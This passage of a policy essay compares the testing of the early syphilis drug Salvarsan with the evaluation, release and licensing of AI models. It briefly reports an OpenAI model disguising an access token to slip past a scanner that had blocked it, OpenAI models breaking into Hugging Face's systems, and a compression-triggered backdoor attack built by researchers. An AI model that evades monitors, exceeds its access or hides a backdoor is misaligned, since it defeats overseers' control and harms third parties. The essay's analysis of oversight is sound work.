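The mistake also did little to hold back his search. *Chemical Structure Elucidation in the Development of Inorganic Drugs* points out that chemists would have made much the same derivatives of Salvarsan even if they had known about the rings, because they were changing the groups attached to each unit, not how the units joined. The earlier mistake about atoxyl, by contrast, had persuaded chemists that there was almost nothing they could change.

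A laboratory can screen a product successfully, and doctors can use it, without a correct description of what it is. But without that description, nobody can check whether a new batch matches it. Two batches of Salvarsan could contain the right percentage of arsenic and still differ in toxicity, so makers had to test the effects of each one. British law later recognised this problem. The James Lind Library's *Why the MRC Therapeutic Trials Committee didn't introduce controlled clinical trials* quotes the Therapeutic Substances Act of 1925, which set up licensing for substances whose purity or potency "cannot be adequately tested by chemical means". The Act listed Salvarsan as one of these substances.

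### The British copies

War cut Britain off from German drugs in August 1914. Within weeks Burroughs Wellcome was making its own version of Salvarsan, called Kharsivan. The government's new Medical Research Committee had recruited several of the firm's staff. This left the firm short of people who could test the drug, so the Committee took on part of the testing.

According to the James Lind Library, McDonagh objected in 1915 that two drugs could match chemically and still differ in other ways, and he wanted results from patients instead of animal tests of purity. He also suspected that the German patents left out or disguised important steps, so a firm that followed them exactly might make something different. His general point was sound, and stronger than he could have known, because nobody then knew the correct structure and so nobody could show that two samples were identical. His evidence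 that the copies were worse was weak, because he had seen several toxic reactions but had no comparable count for the German drug.

The Committee responded sensibly at first, asking doctors to record every case, including the maker's serial number for the batch, the dose, the precautions taken with the water and any unusual symptoms. One of the most important replies came from H. C. Lucey at a military hospital in Woolwich, who had given 600 injections of Kharsivan and judged it "every bit as potent" as the original.

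Six hundred injections are enough to show that sores heal and to count common reactions, but they reveal almost nothing about deaths. At the rate later reported for Britain, one death per 30,000 injections, a copy ten times as dangerous would have about an 82% chance of causing no deaths in 600 injections. Doctors would have needed roughly 9,000 injections without a death to rule out a risk that high. They would also have needed to give the German drug to similar patients at the same time, and hardly any of it was available.

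The British army in France reported high cure rates, but its estimates of side effects varied so much that nobody could validly compare the British, French and German products. The Committee recognised this privately but said in public that the British drug was as good as the German one, and it kept defending the drug after the war.

Kharsivan may well have been as good, and doctors had a strong reason to use it because the main alternative was mercury. The Committee could have said that it had seen no sign of extra danger, that it could not yet compare the two drugs properly, and that doctors should keep sending records. That would have justified using Kharsivan without claiming that the drugs were equivalent, which nobody had shown.

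In March 1919, officials were still partly assuming that the substitutes resembled Ehrlich's drug. When a member of Parliament asked what guarantee there was, the minister replied that nearly all the makers held licences to use the original patented processes, so the "presumption" was that their products were similar (Hansard, 1919). He added that the Committee had all the approved substitutes tested before sale. Similarly, *Trade Commission Acts on Salvarsan Patent* (1917) reports that American makers could get a licence only if they followed the Public Health Service's rules for making and testing the drug.

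### One set of weights, many products

A computer can copy a model's weights exactly, so AI developers do not have Hoechst's problem of uneven batches. But the weights are only part of what people use, much as the powder was only part of the injection.

A model's standing instructions can greatly affect its behavior. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to the code and instructions around the model and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The update had been active for about 16 hours. Tests of the model under its previous instructions would not have predicted the posts.

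Tools can let a model act on a bad answer. A model that can only write text might describe how to get an access token past a scanner, but OpenAI's unreleased long-running model could run programs and got one through.

A test made up of single questions also cannot detect whether a model's safeguards weaken during a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on.

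Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by rounding each weight to take up less memory. This often changes a model's behavior only slightly, but the change can be large. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built models that behaved well at full precision and harmfully after compression. They first trained a model to behave harmfully and worked out which range of values would round to each of its compressed weights. They then retrained the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The retrained model would pass a test at full precision, but compressing it would restore the harmful behavior. Because this was a deliberate attack, it does not show how often ordinary compression causes harm, but it shows that a test of the full model can miss the fault completely.

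Four sets of standing instructions, five sets of tools, three levels of compression and four lengths of conversation make 240 versions of the product from a single set of weights. If a developer spreads 3,000 trials evenly across them and sees no failures, the average failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But each version has had only 12 or 13 trials, so any one of them could still fail more than 20% of the time. The developer should therefore concentrate testing on the versions that could do most harm, such as those with powerful tools and long sessions.

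### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. One of them, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena with a score of 1,417. Meta earned that score with an experimental version that it had customised for conversation and that the public could not download. Its announcement said the version was experimental, but many readers took the score to describe the model they could get. When Arena tested the public version a few days later, it ranked about 32nd.

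This problem was separate from Meta's 27 private variants. Picking the best of 27 inflates the winner's score, but that score still comes from testing the winner. Here the score came from a different model than the one released, so collecting more votes for the experimental version would have made its score more accurate without making it more relevant to the public version.

Meta had published the weights of the public version, so anyone with enough computing power could discover the mismatch by running that version and comparing its answers with those on Arena. With a closed model, outsiders can only send prompts to the company's servers. Singh and colleagues warned that nothing guaranteed a model on the leaderboard matched the one a company offered its customers.

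A milder case came up in 2026, when Anthropic used its alignment results for Claude Mythos 5 to judge Claude Fable 5 as well. Anthropic disclosed this, and the inference was safer than the British presumption about Kharsivan because the two models had the same weights. Fable's extra safeguards should also have made it less dangerous.

Even so, a safeguard can change what a model does next. OpenAI's long-running model started disguising the access token only after a scanner blocked it. A developer that adds a safeguard should rerun at least some of the alignment tests with the safeguard in place, especially those in which the model meets an obstacle partway through a task.

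### Exact copies and hashes

A developer can prove that two sets of weights are identical, which no maker of Salvarsan could do for two batches. The usual method is to compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from each file. SHA-256, a common type, produces 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and the chance that two different files have the same string by accident is negligible.

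A developer could publish the hash of the weights it tested. Anyone who downloads an open model could then calculate the hash and check that it matches. For a closed model, somebody with access to the company's servers would have to check, because customers never see the weights. The developer can also hash the standing instructions, the settings and the software that runs the model, but not everything the model will encounter, such as web pages that change every day.

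A released model can have the same weights as the tested one and still behave differently. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic had not changed the model. Like the fevers from impure water, these problems came from how the product was delivered. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's regular tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

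A hash also cannot show whether a change matters. Rewording one harmless line of the standing instructions changes their hash as completely as removing every safety rule would. After a mismatch, someone needs to find out what changed and decide whether to test again.

A name is a much weaker guide than a hash to whether the released product is the one that was tested. Lloyd shows that Ehrlich's laboratory gave different numbers even to different salts of the same compound, so 605 and 606 were two forms of one drug. AI companies, however, often keep a model's name when they update it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Many also offer dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, and a published test result should identify one of these.

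### When a change calls for a new test

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and developers would probably stop making small improvements. A more practical rule is to repeat the tests whose results the change could plausibly alter:

| Change | What to test before release |
|---|---|
| Further training of the weights, including a last round after the main tests | The full set of safety tests, because training can alter any behaviour |
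| Compression | The compressed model itself, on the same prompts as the original |
| New standing instructions | Refusals, honesty, flattery and resistance to manipulation |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Whole tasks in which the model uses the tool, in a sandbox |
| Longer sessions or memory of past conversations | Sessions as long as those users will have |
| New servers or serving software | A fixed set of prompts, repeated regularly after release as well |

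The first row applies to xAI's Grok 4 Fast, whose published results came from a near-final checkpoint. The remaining training may have changed little, but xAI could have checked this by repeating a sample of the tests on the final model.

Developers' own policies leave more to judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new models and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI makes an existing model available, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, when an earlier safety report no longer reasonably fits. The list is sensible, but OpenAI decides what counts as significant. The framework deals with severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, so an update that only made a model more flattering would not trigger it.

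Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment when a model had about four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Numerical thresholds leave less room for dispute, but these measured growth in ability, so adding a single line to the standing instructions would not have met either one.

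The reviews in OpenAI's November 2026 policy take place when a model moves to a wider group of users, so a change to a model that is already public needs its own rule.

Some changes cannot wait for a full round of tests, particularly when the current version is already causing harm. The safest quick fix is usually to restore an earlier version with its original instructions and settings, because the developer already has test results and a record of public use for that combination. Hoechst could not do this when a batch went wrong, so it had to make and test another.

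## Who runs the tests and who can stop a release

A test protects nobody if the people who see a bad result release the product anyway. Premise 5 of the argument from Ehrlich's precedent is that someone is able and willing to stop a release based on the results. In 1910 that person was mainly Ehrlich. He had led the work on Salvarsan, decided which doctors could have it first, and had close ties to the company that would sell it.

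### Ehrlich, the state and Hoechst

Germany already had a system for stopping bad medicines, but it covered sera, medicines made from animal blood. Hoechst began selling a diphtheria serum in August 1894, when the scandal over Koch's tuberculin was still fresh, and officials moved quickly. According to Hüntelmann (2011), in *Pharmaceutical Markets in the German Empire*, pharmacies could sell only state-certified serum from April 1895. A state laboratory tested every batch, and a medical officer watched production in each factory. The manufacturer paid this officer, who answered to the state.

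Ehrlich became director of the state laboratory in 1896, and it moved to Frankfurt in 1899. *Paul Ehrlich as a Commercial Scientist and Research Administrator* (Liebenau, 1990) describes his already close ties to industry. In March 1894 he had agreed to supply Hoechst with diphtheria antitoxin and work exclusively with the company for fifteen years. Hüntelmann reports that Ehrlich had to cancel his industry contracts before he could become director. Both accounts can be true, but cancelling the contracts clearly didn't end his ties to industry.

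From 1906 Ehrlich also ran the Georg Speyer Haus, which a banker's widow had endowed and where his staff developed Salvarsan. Before the Salvarsan patent of 1909, Hoechst patented eight to ten substances a year on his behalf, and it made and sold Salvarsan worldwide. Liebenau found in the company's archives that Hoechst regarded the Speyer Haus as an extension of its own laboratory. The company commented on every change in the institute's staff or research, and the two often exchanged samples and test runs.

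Ehrlich certified sera from Hoechst and its competitors while leading research that Hoechst patented. The financial arrangements are less clear. Liebenau reports that the institute received a percentage of profits as a fee for testing, but he mentions this while discussing Cassella, the dye company where Benda worked. Hoechst may have had a similar arrangement.

### Were the Salvarsan tests biased?

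Most of the favouritism that Liebenau describes concerns sera. Ehrlich thought some manufacturers were incapable of following his procedures carefully. Every manufacturer had to collect fresh standard toxin from his laboratory about every three weeks, which helped the firms that had started early, especially Hoechst. The institute also advised doctors on which commercial serum to use. In Liebenau's view, the institute was in a sense "simply unofficially endorsing Hoechst biologicals". People had feared this from the start. The guest list for the institute's opening in 1899 gave some of Hoechst's representatives other affiliations, apparently to make the company less conspicuous.

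Even so, the favoured product seems to have been good. In 1896 the British medical journal *The Lancet* tested diphtheria sera from nine makers in five countries, and those from Hoechst and another German firm, Schering, were clearly the best.

Liebenau neither shows nor claims that anyone hid or altered a test of Salvarsan. Ehrlich presumably had a motive to see the drug succeed, but that is not evidence that the results were biased. Doctors in several countries saw the healed sores, which bias could hardly explain.

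Independence could have mattered more in judging deaths, because someone had to decide whether the drug, the disease or the doctor was to blame. Ehrlich mostly blamed the doctors and may often have been right, but he had a reputation and a commercial partner to protect, so his opinion was weaker evidence than a neutral investigator's would have been.

The same distinction applies to AI developers. Outsiders can check a company's report that its model completed 80% of a public set of tasks by running the tasks again. But when a company judges that the bad actions its monitor missed were of low severity, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, outsiders have to trust that judgement unless they can see the evidence.

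Nobody outside Ehrlich's circle had to approve Salvarsan the way the state approved sera. Hüntelmann dates central state testing of Salvarsan to the 1920s, a decade after it went on sale.

### How American law added a veto

When Salvarsan reached the United States in January 1911, federal drug law dealt mainly with purity and labelling. A company did not have to prove that a new drug was safe or effective. Congress added these requirements in two steps, each after a disaster.

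In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, dissolved in a poisonous solvent. It had not tested the mixture for safety, and more than 100 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time.

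The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies after doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women. The 1962 amendments required companies to show from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also ended automatic approval, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who studies the FDA, describes the modern system in Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast. He calls the agency a "veto player" that stands between research and the market. Before it decides, a drug usually goes through three phases of trials in people:

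- In phase 1, people without the disease take the drug, and researchers look mainly for toxic effects.
- In phase 2, people with the disease take it. Researchers look further at safety and begin to study whether the drug works, often by comparing these patients with others who don't receive it.
- In phase 3, researchers run large randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, to measure how well it works.

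Drug companies run these trials, although Carpenter says many people believe the FDA does. The modern system therefore still has the conflict of interest that Ehrlich had, but the FDA specifies much of what companies must test, examines the results and can refuse approval. Carpenter thinks that without this veto, companies would run fewer randomised trials and doctors would have less rigorous evidence about which drugs work.

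Three phases of trials would still not have answered every question about Salvarsan. At the later British death rate, a phase 3 trial that gave the drug to 3,000 people would have had only about a 50% chance of including even one death. A regulator therefore also needs reports from doctors after the drug goes on sale.

Carpenter explains that the FDA also sometimes accepts a stand-in measure, or "surrogate endpoint", such as a shrinking tumour, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. He is open to wider use of these measures if someone keeps following the patients after approval.

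### The case for approving AI models

An honest developer can read its test results correctly and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else. Suppose releasing a model would earn the company $1 billion and bring users another $2 billion in benefits, but carries a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. If the company would have to pay only $10 billion of that damage, its expected cost is $0.5 billion, which is less than it would earn by releasing. The expected cost to society is $5 billion, which is more than the total benefit of $3 billion, and a regulator with a veto could stop the release.

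Several people and organisations have proposed such a veto for frontier models, the most capable ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2023 that governments could learn from the FDA's oversight. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval scheme and recommends introducing it in steps. Some of its recommendations are urgent, and governments should seriously pursue several others before applying approval rules to frontier models. This order makes sense because a regulator without good tests would have little basis for approving or rejecting a model.

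In a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell, Carpenter argued that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI poorly, partly because it is hard to define the product that the regulator would approve.

Proposals from 2026 build on an executive order that President Trump signed in June, which invited developers to let the government examine their models before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order set out the basic structure of a workable system but should have made participation mandatory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of trust in institutions. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the AI developer Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

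### Objections to approval

Carpenter explains that the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, with a particular dose and way of taking it. A general-purpose AI model is not limited to particular uses in this way, and the same model may draft letters in one office and control software in another. A regulator could approve particular uses, such as operating a power grid. It could also leave ordinary uses alone and test only for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. This narrower testing would be manageable, but it would not have stopped the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

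Success is also harder to define for an AI model than for a drug. Doctors can see whether a patient's sore has healed, but experts disagree about what counts as honest or safe behaviour in a long conversation. A regulator that insists on numerical results may approve models that score well on whatever is easiest to measure. This is a good reason to let experts block a release on their own judgement, though a company will find such a refusal much harder to challenge than one based on test scores.

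Speed is a more practical problem. Carpenter warns that a regulator who thinks only about what can go wrong will keep useful drugs off the market by delaying them or making them too expensive to develop. Officials have some reason to be too cautious, since the public blames them more readily for approving a harmful product than for keeping a good one off the market. AI developers also release models much faster than drug companies release drugs. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available 13 days after announcing it, so even a 30-day review could have more than doubled the wait.

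Delaying a release can also make users less safe. On one set of hidden-instruction attacks, OpenAI's older model failed about 18 times as often as its newer one, and each month of review would have kept people on the older model. A sensible rule would therefore require a full review only for models that reach a dangerous level of ability, and just the relevant tests for smaller updates.

Testing costs burden small developers most. Timo Minssen, a law professor in Copenhagen, says in the same podcast as Carpenter that trials of high-risk medical devices can take years and cost millions of dollars, which keeps start-ups out of the market.

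The German serum system had this effect too. Manufacturers had to pay an entrance fee, and Hüntelmann describes a small firm in the town of Hoechst, Müller & Pröscher, whose partnership broke up when the bill arrived. The Hoechst company later proposed mandatory testing for some animal sera, despite the expense, and Hüntelmann notes that such testing kept newcomers out of the market. A large AI company that supports licensing may be sincere, but the rule could also protect it from competitors. A licensing threshold based on dangerous abilities would exempt most small firms.

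Approval can also make a manufacturer less willing to compensate buyers when its product fails. Makers of a serum against a deadly pig disease had offered to compensate farmers whose animals died despite immunisation. They withdrew the offer once state testing seemed to guarantee the serum's quality. A law on AI approval could prevent this by keeping developers liable for harm after the regulator approves a model.

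There is also a constitutional objection in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### Medical AI as a narrower case

Many of these difficulties shrink when an AI system has one medical job, such as helping doctors recognise skin cancer. Researchers could first test the system on old photographs with known diagnoses, then run it in a clinic without showing doctors its answers. Finally, they could run a trial that randomly chooses which patients' doctors see its advice, and measure the share of cancers that doctors miss. If that share is 10% without the system and 5% with it, the trial would need about 435 patients with cancer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

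Regulators have a lot of experience with medical devices that use AI. According to Minssen, the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI or machine learning. Devices built on language models are harder to assess because they can produce almost any answer. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on them that covers evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards.

The paper proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that explains a leaflet to a patient would rank low on both, and one that orders treatment by itself would rank high. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports this approach in principle in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly set rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

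The paper also discusses medical devices built on a general-purpose model. The company selling the device may know little about how someone else trained that model. According to Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it. The FDA has a similar arrangement for drugs, which lets the maker of a gel capsule disclose its ingredients to the agency without revealing them to the drug company. Information about the model would help the FDA judge the device, but it would not give anyone a veto over the general model, which the developer could keep selling for other purposes.

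### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have meanwhile begun to give outsiders inside access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

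The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, but less than twice as fast. In an unpublished version that METR could read, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a correction outsiders could not have made from the public report alone.

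However, they can't fully check METR's work either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR was at least free to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

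Redactions had mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, METR left out nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since a company's research speed is a more sensitive commercial secret than most.

OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Because models change so quickly, a delay can make a report outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and was publishing test results for its successor, GPT-6.2, in November, so a report on Astra delayed by three months would have described a model many customers had stopped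 using.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with ties that close to a client would normally have to step aside.

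I think this is right about authority but underrates the value of information. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, and the medical officer in a German serum factory answered to the state even though the manufacturer paid the salary. METR has no such power behind it. But its report still gave the public a clearer account of something Anthropic's report had left vague, and a company that expects an outsider to read its private estimates has more reason to describe them fairly.

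### Licensing in practice

The US government has more power than its executive order suggests. The order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

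Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model falls under the framework. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass the benchmark, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark is any good.

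Within weeks the government had intervened in two releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which was already public. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the administration had pressured OpenAI to limit the release.

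Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it similarly in June. The label seems fair, since a company that has watched the government force a competitor's model off the market will not treat a request as optional.

The Trump administration's licensing of AI models is very different from the FDA's licensing of drugs. A drug company knows roughly what evidence it must supply. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly finalised its AI framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and who is allowed to read it.

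Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out political motives. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and the Transformer article suggests that this dispute explains the action against Fable more than any danger from the model does. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer also worries about the treatment of politically unfavoured companies. The government may have had a sound security reason, but outsiders can't tell without published criteria.

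One alternative is to keep testing truly voluntary. The James Madison Institute points out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a step towards self-regulation. Voluntary testing can produce good evidence without giving officials power they could use for political ends. But it leaves the final decision on release with the developer, whose incentives were the reason for wanting a regulator.

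The table compares who can do what in the United States in late 2026, with a new drug included for contrast.

| Who | What they can do | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Hold back, restrict or withdraw a model | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | See internal information and publish reports, subject to redaction | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Work within an agreed scope and publish, subject to redaction and requests for delay | No |
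| The Commerce Department | Apply export controls and put pressure on developers | Yes, in practice |
| The FDA, for a new drug | Refuse approval until the company proves safety and effectiveness | Yes, by law |

Premise 5 does not fail outright for AI, because developers sometimes use their power to stop. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused training. But the premise holds only as long as managers choose caution over revenue, or officials choose to act under rules that outsiders cannot read.

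### The disease and the update

How much caution a release needs also depends on what people gain from it. If syphilis killed one in 50 of those it infected and Salvarsan killed one patient in 4,300, the drug saved more lives than it took if it prevented more than one in 86 deaths from syphilis. Doctors in 1910 could therefore reasonably accept a good deal of uncertainty about the drug.

The benefit of a new AI model is its improvement over the model people already have. That improvement may be small, as when an update makes a chatbot slightly more pleasant. If 500 million people receive such an update and it seriously harms one in a million, it seriously harms 500 people. It would make sense to accept more risk for a model that could bring much larger benefits, for example by helping researchers find new treatments. The developer should have to say which kind of model it is releasing, and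 should not use the promise of medical breakthroughs to justify releasing a model that only makes conversation slightly better.

### Patients and bystanders

The people who risked their lives on Salvarsan were mostly the people it might cure, though their consent was often doubtful. Alt's patients were in a mental hospital, and many had a disease that attacks the brain. The two patients Wechselmann had followed longest were children. Each of them still stood to gain from the treatment, and other people probably gained too, because a patient whose sores had healed was less likely to infect anyone.

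An AI model may benefit one person and hurt a stranger. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients are harmed whether or not they have ever used AI. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Thalidomide is a closer medical precedent for this than Salvarsan, because the mother took the drug and the child was injured.

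A user can accept a risk to themselves by clicking a button, but cannot accept one on behalf of the public. This is a strong reason to involve a government in decisions about models that could cause large-scale harm, but a much weaker one for a model whose worst likely fault is giving its user bad advice about a recipe.

### Harm that withdrawal cannot undo

A doctor who stopped giving Salvarsan could prevent further deaths but could not reverse earlier ones. Withdrawing an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers can likewise prevent further harm but not undo past harm. Once OpenAI began replacing the flattering version of GPT-4o, it finished within about a day, and Anthropic took its two models offline when the government required it.

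Withdrawing a model after release doesn't work if anyone can download its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Suppose a model enables ten serious crimes a day and its developer finds out after 30 days. If the developer can switch the model off, the total is 300 crimes. If people have copies and use them at the same rate for two years, the total is about 7,300.

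Withdrawing a closed model cannot undo some of the harm it has already done. It will not recover stolen data or make people forget weapon instructions the model has given them. For such harms, monitoring after release is a poor substitute for testing beforehand. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights also needs stronger evidence before release than one that can still switch the model off.
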